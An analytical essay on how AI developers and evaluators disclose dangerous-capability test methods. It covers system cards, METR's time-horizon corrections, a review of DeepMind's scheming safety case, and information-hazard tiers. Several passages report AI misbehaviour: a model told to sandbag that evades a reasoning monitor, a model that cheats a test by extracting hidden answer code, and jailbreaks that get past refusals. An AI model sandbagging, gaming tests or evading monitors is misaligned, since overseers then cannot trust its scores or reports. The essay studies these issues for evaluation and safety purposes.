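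Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than take the companies' word for their results, even for the companies that disclosed the most. This worries them because companies have a commercial reason to test lightly or under-report. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, because the available evidence could not rule out a serious risk.

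### What the 2026 reports add

OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. The card contains many of the basic facts that STREAM covers. Besides TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used three tests of whether Astra could help a novice with laboratory work:

| Test | Questions | Format | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
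| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | Pick every correct statement | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Short written answer | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Four options | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

Some of this responds to criticisms made in 2025. OpenAI now runs the virology test in the harder format that SecureBio prefers. It also sets a numerical threshold for each test and explains where the number came from. With TroubleshootingBench included, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk for biology as a precaution. It says that laboratory trials might change this conclusion, and that two of the four tests may have become too easy to be useful.

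OpenAI discloses much less about elicitation. It says in general terms that it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the scores are a lower bound on what the model could do. (Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools or guides it through several steps.) The descriptions of the three tests do not include the prompts or the tools. OpenAI does estimate what the model would cost to run, which gives some idea of the computing effort, but a reviewer still couldn't tell whether a more determined tester would have raised the score by five points or by thirty.

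The scores have two decimal places but no margin of error in the text. On the 60-question test, chance alone gives a margin of about 12 points either side of 63.33%. The ProtocolQA score of 41.36% on 108 questions works out to about 44.7 correct answers, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit. OpenAI doesn't specify which in its description of the test.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI describes an experiment in far more detail. It told Astra to do badly on purpose on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, collected three answers to each, and reported 95% confidence intervals. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed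 covertly. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to, but it gives readers a reason to want more detail about elicitation, because a low score could also be the result of deliberate underperformance.

The timing of publication limits what reviewers can do. In *Path to Astra*, a post published shortly before the release, OpenAI promised details of its testing in the system card "at launch", so outsiders who relied on the card couldn't comment on the method until the model was out. They could still prompt corrections afterwards. OpenAI keeps a dated change log, and in September it corrected scores on a health test it had misconfigured and added a longer account of the limitations of its alignment tests.

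Anthropic spreads its evidence over several documents. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases part of its risk assessment on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed and considers at least as capable overall. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names cyber tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym and refers readers to an August 2026 risk report, whose public version is redacted. Comparing a new model with a more capable one is a sensible way to save effort, but a reader who wants to check the conclusion has to find the older model's results and decide whether the comparison holds. McCaslin and colleagues count only what a single document contains, partly to spare readers that search.

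### Results with and without safeguards

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The score without safeguards approximates what an attacker could get after a successful jailbreak (prompting the model past its refusals), and the difference between the two scores measures how much the safeguards help. Citing earlier work by Bowen and others, they warn that companies may selectively report results only for the protected model, which can make it look harmless even if it would be dangerous once someone broke the safeguards.

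A model doesn't always perform best with its refusals switched off, though. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without. The extra training that removes refusals may also damage some of the model's abilities. On those two tests, a developer who reported only the scores of the version without safeguards would have understated the risk.

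For Astra's biological tests, OpenAI used a different method. It counted every question that the model refused, or answered only in a deliberately safe way, as correct. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, this raised the score from the equivalent of 38 correct answers to 54. The threshold of 80% is 48 correct answers, so the adjustment moved Astra from below the threshold to above it. Leaving out the 16 reclassified questions instead would give a score of 38 out of 44, or about 86%.

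OpenAI calls the adjusted figure a conservative upper bound, which is fair if the method finds all the refusals. It doesn't measure how the model would perform without safeguards, because Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong. Publishing both numbers is better than publishing either alone, because readers can see that the result depends on 16 questions Astra did not fully answer and that a run without refusals would be useful.

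### What the UK's institute publishes and keeps back

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, asks developers for both the model version they plan to release and a helpful-only version, with the ability to switch safeguards on and off. It publishes less about what it does with them.

AISI stated in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) that it keeps the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A developer that knew the tests could train its model to do well on them, or to look harmless. AISI said it would publish a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It also said that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to declare any system "safe".

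The same document gives little of the detail needed to interpret one of its results. AISI reported that the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years, but did not give the format of the questions, the names of the models or a human score for comparison. It was more open about the limits of a study of cyberattacks it did with the security firm Trail of Bits, noting that the findings were expert judgements and that there was no comparison group working without AI.

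Within a few months, AISI was publishing more about its methods. In an update that May, AISI (2024) explained that its tests measured whether a model complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and completed tasks. Another AI model graded some of the answers, and where necessary AISI compared those grades with human ones on a sample. Ten days before the update, AISI had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source and invited others to run their own tests with it and build on it (AISI, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024).

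The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its own tests in Inspect, open-source software that handles prompts, tools, multi-turn conversations and grading. Anyone can check the code for errors, as programmers did with CovidSim, but they can't learn from it which questions AISI asks, how its experts wrote the marking schemes, or which score would worry the institute.

AISI has since published more than the 2024 statement would suggest. In spring 2026, it published an evaluation of the cyber abilities of a named model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that the model was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. It also posted an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage safety research.

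Some of AISI's findings now appear in developers' own reports. OpenAI's Astra system card includes AISI's results on whether the model could evade monitoring, and it states the gaps in that testing more plainly than most developers do. AISI had limited time, did not finish testing Astra as an agent, and noted that contamination might have inflated one of its estimates. It did not directly test whether Astra could get past a monitor, so it made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

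Much of the information outsiders lack is probably already written down. Before it gets access to a model, the AI Security Institute (AISI) prepares a document with the risk model, tasks, human comparison, scoring rules, elicitation plan and the kind of headline claims it expects to make. Its research directors and outside advisers review the work. AISI calls this preregistration, but in most sciences a preregistration is a public or at least time-stamped record, which lets others check later whether the researchers changed their plan. AISI's fear of manipulation is a good reason to withhold the questions, and perhaps the elicitation plan, but a weaker reason to withhold how many experts took a test or how often the automatic grader agreed with them, particularly once the testing is over.

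## What has scrutiny of evaluation methods found?

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes far more about its best-known method than the AI Security Institute does about its tests. Anyone can download the analysis code and raw results behind METR's "time horizon", a measure of the length of software tasks an AI system can complete. The time horizon measures general ability rather than a specific danger, but the tasks include cybersecurity and machine-learning work, and METR prioritizes measurements that help people assess the risks of AI systems acting on their own. This openness makes the time horizon a good case for checking whether publication leads to corrections.

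### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR uses 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do timed attempts at most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies mainly on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

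METR fits a curve to the results of each AI model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the two numbers that METR adjusts until the curve fits. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which determines the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon, for example, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

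A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for 12 hours. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

METR has published only about 15% of the tasks, so outsiders can't check whether most of them were sensible. They can check how METR calculated a time horizon from the recorded successes and failures.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which METR (2026) explained in a note later that month. The program was supposed to choose the curve that best fitted the results, but it also penalised steeper curves in proportion to β², a common technique called regularisation. This made every curve too shallow. The most capable models succeed at most of the tasks, which leaves few failures to constrain their curves at long task lengths, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing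 the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

METR doesn't identify who noticed the mistake in its note. The mistake had apparently been there since METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Neither a year of public attention nor peer review of the paper on the method at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had led to a correction.

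The note also covers other choices that METR could reasonably have made. Several of them change the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by more than the correction did:

| Method | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours |
| The same slope β for every AI model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| An adjustment for errors in the human times (very uncertain) | 7 hours 38 minutes |

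The shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better than any other method METR tried. In another check, METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had kept the curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply.

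METR had never claimed much precision for its estimates. In January, METR (2026) had published a warning from one of the method's main authors that many people overstate their precision, and that the margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction. Nearly all the alternatives fall inside that margin. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The data on how long humans take is also weak for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and its estimates for unmeasured tasks are often wrong by a factor of two or three. Public code makes these weaknesses easier to analyse, but fixing them would require more people to do long tasks.

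### What outsiders found in METR's data

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and checked how well it predicted results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting.

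The relationship was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI models. An AI model could therefore appear to improve tenfold within that range with a fairly small gain in ability. The new curve predicted held-out results better on all 12 of the statisticians' measures, though the margins of error were wide for most individual models. Some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

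These horizons are mostly for models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart. So their correction matters more for the history of AI progress than for deciding whether to release a model now.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curve in METR's data can't show that an AI system becomes less likely to fail with each minute it spends on a task, because the curve mixes tasks of different difficulty. Several analysts had mistakenly inferred this from the curve's shape. If the chance of failure did fall this way, long and dangerous projects would be more feasible than results on short tasks suggest.

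For example, suppose an AI has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and it attempts equal numbers of each. Its average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After 30 minutes it has failed at nearly all the hard tasks, so about 95% of the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, and the average risk in the next minute is only about 1.5%. The average has fallen by almost three-quarters, although the risk within each task stayed constant.

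Zhao then used METR's repeated runs of each task. If the risk per minute is constant, succeeding twice at a 10-minute task is as likely as succeeding once at a 20-minute task of the same type. If the risk rises during a task, two short successes are more likely than one long one. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising risk, the opposite of what the analysts had inferred. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also has to assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data can't confirm. The proof that the curve doesn't settle the question is much more secure than the evidence for a rising risk. Outsiders could do this work only because METR published the result of each run and not just its final scores.

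### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than it had with any public model on the same testing software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval (13 to 11,400 hours) because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Changing only the scoring rule therefore raised the estimate about 24-fold.

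Reasonable arguments support more than one of these rules. A model that extracts hidden source code has not shown that it can do the programming task, so scoring the attempt as a success would overstate its programming ability. But it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which is relevant to a cyber evaluation, and scoring the attempt as a plain failure hides that. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. A report that gave only the 11.3-hour figure would have looked much more reassuring than the evidence justified.

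METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion did not depend on the disputed measurement. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked any that depended on confidential information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

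### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts:

- To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and of the setting it operates in) and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
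- Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

DeepMind also released the tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six then reviewed the case for about one day a week over three months, roughly four person-months in total. The reviewers read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing one another. They mapped ways the model could cause harm, looked for counterexamples, checked whether the cited literature supported the claims, and wrote three opposing arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

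The reviewers could see some of the problems from the text alone. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It limited the case to "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether DeepMind had used the case in its release decision. These gaps matter because a model that is harmless in a research team's sandbox could do far more damage with access to the code for Android or Google Search.

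The reviewers' most important objection was to the first part of the argument. DeepMind had assumed that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model without such skill would also fail to cause it. The reviewers responded with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

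The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss didn't reach the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's claim was about deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike still makes DeepMind's premise doubtful, because it shows how much damage one accepted change can do, and a saboteur could try to make a harmful change look like an ordinary mistake.

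On the second part, Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose. In their opposing arguments, the reviewers added that AI systems can act faster than employees and produce more work than people can check, and that high-stakes industries never rely on product tests alone but also examine the organisation's procedures.

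The review reduced what readers could infer from Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, but it didn't change any score or show that the model was dangerous. Some of the objections, such as those about departures from the reviewers' preferred format for a safety case, are less serious than others. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe. This is a standard technique in safety engineering for countering a developer's bias, but it makes a favourable verdict unlikely. Even so, the six reviewers, who worked mostly from published documents, found that a central premise of the argument was doubtful. Reviewers can also see unpublished evidence, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

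### Errors in the questions themselves

A sound method still gives wrong results if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI keeps most problems private in FrontierMath, its test of very hard mathematics. In June 2026 it released a corrected version of the test after errors affected 42% of the problems. The hardest section shrank from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI also found faulty marking when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test.

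Neither test measures dangerous abilities, but the same fault could easily mislead someone using a biology test. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows half the answers will score about 42.5%, and a developer with a threshold of 45% will conclude that it fell short. The problem is smaller if the threshold is based on the scores of experts who took the same test rather than a fixed number, because the wrong key lowers the experts' scores too.

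The correction of FrontierMath is hard to credit to publication, because Epoch AI corrected its own test and outsiders could not have checked most of the problems. It shows that a specialist organisation can make many errors in a private test and disclose them later, but not how many errors remain in private tests whose owners have never looked for them or have not disclosed what they found.

### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

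For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many claimed to measure a broad quality, such as reasoning or safety, whose definition was vague or disputed. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. OpenAI likewise gave Astra's biology scores without margins of error. The reviewers could find these faults by reading the papers, without running any models.

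Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a related criticism of scheming evaluations in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, researchers in both fields were too quick to see human traits, relied on striking anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. If a tester tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs and the model then lies, the tester needs a comparison run without that instruction to tell whether the model was scheming or doing as it was told.

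Summerfield and colleagues worried that testers were exaggerating the evidence for scheming, while Barrett and colleagues worried that DeepMind had exaggerated the evidence against it. They could both be right, since a few artificial tasks may be too weak to support either conclusion. A developer that fixed only the errors that made its model look dangerous would also end up with a biased test.

### A written virology test and a laboratory trial

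The gap between a test and the danger it is meant to measure is widest in biology. On SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields, and novices using AI scored 28%. Recent AI models working alone score between 55% and 61%, so by this measure they give a beginner better answers than an expert would.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the laboratory trial that CSIS cites and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned the 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet, on tasks that modeled the steps of making a virus. Of the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

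Each question in the virology test presents a problem that an expert has already described in writing. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice the problem, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and carry out that advice by hand. Even on the written test, the novices scored 28%, which suggests that people don't get everything they could from a model, although part of the gap exists because some of the models that scored 55–61% are newer than the ones the novices used.

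The trial is closer to the real threat, but it is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 7.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with AI either doubling the completion rate or considerably lowering it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't establish what a novice could do with a model released in late 2026.

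A developer that relied only on the virology test would probably overestimate how much its model helps a beginner, while one that relied only on the trial might wrongly conclude that the model didn't help at all. Someone has to compare the two methods with each other and with the threat model to see the risk of either mistake.

### How much do these cases prove?

Publication most clearly helps people find errors of calculation and interpretation. Nguyen and Fithian could test METR's straight-line assumption, and Zhao could refute an inference that other analysts had drawn, without asking METR for anything. METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol let any reader see how fragile the measurement was, although METR produced them under a confidentiality agreement. But publication didn't ensure that anyone would find the mistaken penalty quickly.

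Review is better at finding faults in the reasoning from a score to a conclusion. Barrett and colleagues needed DeepMind's written argument, a range of expertise and several months, but not the model's weights. Conference peer review is a lighter process and, as the METR paper shows, can miss a fault that changes the main numbers. Neither kind of review can supply missing evidence. Reviewers could point out that a written test may not predict laboratory work, but only the trial could measure how novices perform.

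These cases are also a selected sample. METR's chart, like CovidSim, is famous enough to attract volunteer reviewers, and people are more likely to write up a review that found a serious fault than one that found nothing. Neither 42% nor METR's 20% is a reliable estimate of the typical error rate for dangerous-capability evaluations.

Confidential evaluations can't be assumed to have fewer faults either, since they also rely on answer keys, scoring rules, human comparisons and assumptions about what a score means. Their faults are less likely to become public. To test whether openness reduces errors, reviewers would need a random sample of public and confidential evaluations, with equal access to both, and would have to count the faults in each group.

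## Which details could help someone misuse AI, and how are they withheld?

Barrett and colleagues could challenge DeepMind's safety case because DeepMind had published its argument and its tests. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is harder to publish, because some of the details might help someone build one. Some parts of an evaluation are much more dangerous to publish than others.

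### What each part could give a malicious reader

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Shevlane and colleagues say that its possible sources in dangerous-capability evaluations include test datasets, elicitation techniques, results and specially trained models. Detailed threat models and records of a model's answers can also be hazardous.

An outline of a threat model gives a malicious reader very little help, because its general points, such as that novices struggle with laboratory work, are already widely known. A full version might compare several routes to a weapon and explain where each usually fails, which could save an attacker a lot of planning. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants at a workshop on the subject supported sharing higher-level insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical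 bodies. Some suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its numerical values, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

A question set's usefulness for training another model depends on its answers. Four hundred multiple-choice answers about common laboratory mistakes would probably add little to a model already trained on the scientific literature, but several hundred expert solutions to rare and dangerous problems could add much more.

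Elicitation techniques that work on one model can also work on others, including models with weaker safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution if finding the technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. A new way of getting past a model's refusals could meet all three conditions, while an instruction to reason step by step meets none because it is common knowledge.

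Results can be hazardous even without instructions, because they show what is possible. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that in the 1940s the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built.

Results can also create an attention hazard, where publication draws attention to a danger even if people could already have found every fact themselves. For example, a ranking of twenty publicly available chatbots by how well they troubleshoot dangerous laboratory work would contain no biology, but it would save a malicious reader from trying all twenty.

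Almost any honest warning about AI and biology creates an attention hazard, so a developer could cite attention hazards to justify withholding nearly anything. That justification is weaker once the developer has itself announced the danger, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-6 Astra as a "High" biological risk.

Testing produces more hazardous material. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that full test transcripts may contain dangerous answers, even though they are among the best evidence for a reviewer. Shevlane and colleagues compare the most inventive research on training dangerously capable models to "gain-of-function" experiments, in which virologists give a virus new abilities.

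The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) covers AI models that design proteins or genetic sequences. A chatbot mostly makes existing knowledge easier to use, but testing whether one of these models can design something harmful might produce a new harmful design. The center therefore recommends proxy tests, for example on a harmless microbe, so that testers don't create hazardous information.

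### How much harm would publication add?

The risk of publishing a detail is how much it adds to the chance of harm, given what an attacker can already get from the scientific literature, search engines and freely downloadable models. Withholding every detail that could conceivably help an attacker would be too strict, because that test would rule out even a biology textbook. The added risk has to be weighed against the chance that outside readers will find an important mistake.

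Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. One is whether attackers would discover the knowledge independently, in which case secrecy achieves little. Another is whether defenders can use it. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more, because the maker can fix the program. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion too readily from computer security. Protecting a population against a new biological virus, for example, takes much longer than fixing a program.

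In computer security, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), an active research community with access to systems has tended to make them more robust, and shutting researchers out does not make them go away. This lesson applies well to errors in a scoring rule, which a developer can correct as soon as somebody points them out, but poorly to a detailed route to a weapon.

The comparison can be written as a rule. Publish a detail if

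a < e × r

where a is the amount by which publication raises the chance of a catastrophe, e is the probability that outside readers find an error that changes the release decision, and r is the amount by which the better decision lowers the chance of the same catastrophe. Suppose that e is 2% and r is 1 in 1,000. The benefit is then 1 in 50,000, and publication is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the risk.

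Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but the rule shows how a middle option changes the calculation. If a small group of trusted reviewers would find three-quarters of the same errors, publishing to everyone adds only 0.5 percentage points to e, and the additional benefit of full publication falls to 1 in 200,000. So the case for keeping a really hazardous detail from the public is much stronger when competent reviewers can see it than when nobody outside the company can.

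Most details of a method, such as the number of experts or how refusals were counted, would give almost no help to someone trying to misuse AI, so even a small chance that a reader will find a mistake in them justifies publishing them.

### Misuse does not explain all of the secrecy

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that some companies have declined to publish the content of their biosecurity tests because of information hazards. That explanation is plausible for the questions themselves.

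The risk of misuse doesn't explain many of the other omissions. Ho and Berg could not find out the highest possible score on one of Anthropic's trials, and Reed and colleagues found that much of what one company left out was the kind of information a competitor had published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba do not name the outside parties they contract with to evaluate risk, while OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies do. These names would be of no obvious use to someone planning a biological attack. The index also found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and that good capability scores help to sell their products.

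Governments also have mixed motives for secrecy. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) says the UK's AI Security Institute most likely marks what it receives from developers as "official-sensitive-commercial". If that is right, the label protects business interests at least as much as public safety.

None of this proves bad faith, since model reports are a lot of work, companies write them under time pressure, and commercial confidentiality can be legitimate. But a company that removes something for commercial reasons should say so, because readers are entitled to be far more sceptical when a company withholds a trade secret than when it withholds the name of a pathogen.

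### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is the most detailed attempt to sort the parts of a biological test by who should see them. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and the tiers reflect preliminary thinking among its members and discussions with experts.

- **Public:** the research question and scientific field, the general method, the profile of any human participants, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. For public benchmarks, developers should report the full methods and results.
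- **Trusted networks:** complete threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the elicitation techniques. The audience includes government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses that someone could exploit, training data, and non-public datasets. Only those who need the information to act on it should see it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national-security agency.

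Who gets to see a detail can depend on the evaluation's result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if doing so would point to an unfixed weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. It could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Waiting for a fix works for a model the developer runs on its own computers. If the weights are public, the developer can't recall copies already downloaded, so a fix may never reach them.

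Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This makes sense because a false reassurance is the error outsiders most need to catch, and the results of a model that failed the test contain little that anyone could misuse. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

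If the rule for withholding a model's name depends on the test results, readers who know the rule can treat a missing name as a clue that the tester found a dangerous capability. A developer could reduce this problem by deciding before the test what it will publish, and when, for each possible outcome.

The experts disagreed most about elicitation. Many wanted developers to publish the techniques, but there was not enough consensus to put them in the public tier. The Forum suggests publishing only the hours spent and the general approach. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the model report to describe the prompts, tools and computing limits. Their approach is better for ordinary techniques, because a reader can't detect weak elicitation from the number of hours.

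The Forum also starts from a more cautious position than the added-risk test. It wants information shared more widely only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create information or attention hazards. Taken literally, that rule does not account for the mistakes that stay hidden when information is withheld. In practice, the Forum puts most of the basic facts about a test in the public tier, so the two approaches differ on fewer items than their wording implies.

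Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, also propose three tiers, but theirs limit what authors can claim when they withhold details. If authors publish everything needed to rerun a test, their claim can have full empirical support. If they show the sensitive parts only to a confidential panel, they can still make a strong but qualified claim. If they can't show them even in confidence, they may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The Forum's tiers set no such limits, so a developer could withhold the decisive evidence and still draw the same conclusion from it.

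### What an attestation adds

When details are too dangerous to print, McCaslin and colleagues accept an attestation instead. This is a public statement by an independent party, such as a government AI institute, that has seen the details. The developer includes the statement in its model report and confirms which details it has shared with that party.

They name several kinds of information that could justify an attestation: detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon or carrying out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. Developers may also use an attestation for other details if they reasonably believe publication would be against the public interest.

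McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact a question without making it useless. Their invented example asks for a way to modify a pathogen. Black bars hide the pathogen, the trait and the genetic change, but the reader can still see that the answer requires a full laboratory procedure. The sample answer replaces each redacted part with a description and a length, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. They also note that the question is close to average difficulty for the test. A biologist could tell from this what kind of skill the test measures, though it contains almost nothing a terrorist could use.

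An attestation is more useful when it states what the reviewers saw and checked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several ways of disclosing an outside assessment, of which simply confirming that it took place provides only limited assurance. For the invented 400-question test, "we have received the questions" would be nearly worthless. A useful attestation might read: "We saw all 400 questions and the answer key. Our virologists checked 60 at random and disagreed with the key on two. The developer removed only pathogen names and one laboratory method from the published example."

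If 15% of the whole key were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain about nine errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be under 1%. Readers who trust the virologists' statement could therefore rule out an error rate that high without seeing any of the questions. They would also know that the developer had not used the redactions to hide a weak scoring rule.

### Sorting the 400-question test

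The table sorts the parts of the invented test, on which the model scored 70%, into the Forum's tiers. Some of the Forum's categories are broad, so a developer could reasonably dispute one or two rows.

| Part of the test | Tier | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outline of the threat model: a novice who would fail at troubleshooting | Public | It is general and widely known |
| Full threat model, with the pathogen and each step | Trusted networks | It could help someone plan |
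| One example question, with the pathogen blacked out | Public | It shows what the test measures |
| All 400 questions, the answer key and the model's saved answers | Private | Together they are training data |
| Four-option format, scoring rule and treatment of the 40 refusals | Public | They contain no biology |
| The experts' number, fields, working conditions and scores | Public | Readers need them to interpret the 70% |
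| The model's name, its score and the margin of error | Public, unless they expose a serious unfixed weakness | The tier depends on the result |
| Hours spent on elicitation and the general approach | Public | They reveal effort, not technique |
| The exact prompt and tools | Trusted networks | The experts did not agree to make them public |
| Any prompt that got past the model's refusals | Private until fixed | Someone could use it at once |

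A reader would need ten items to trust the 70% figure, and all of them except the full elicitation details are in the public tier. In this case, even those details would be harmless to publish, because the developer only asked the model to reason step by step.

### WMDP, a public test built from proxies

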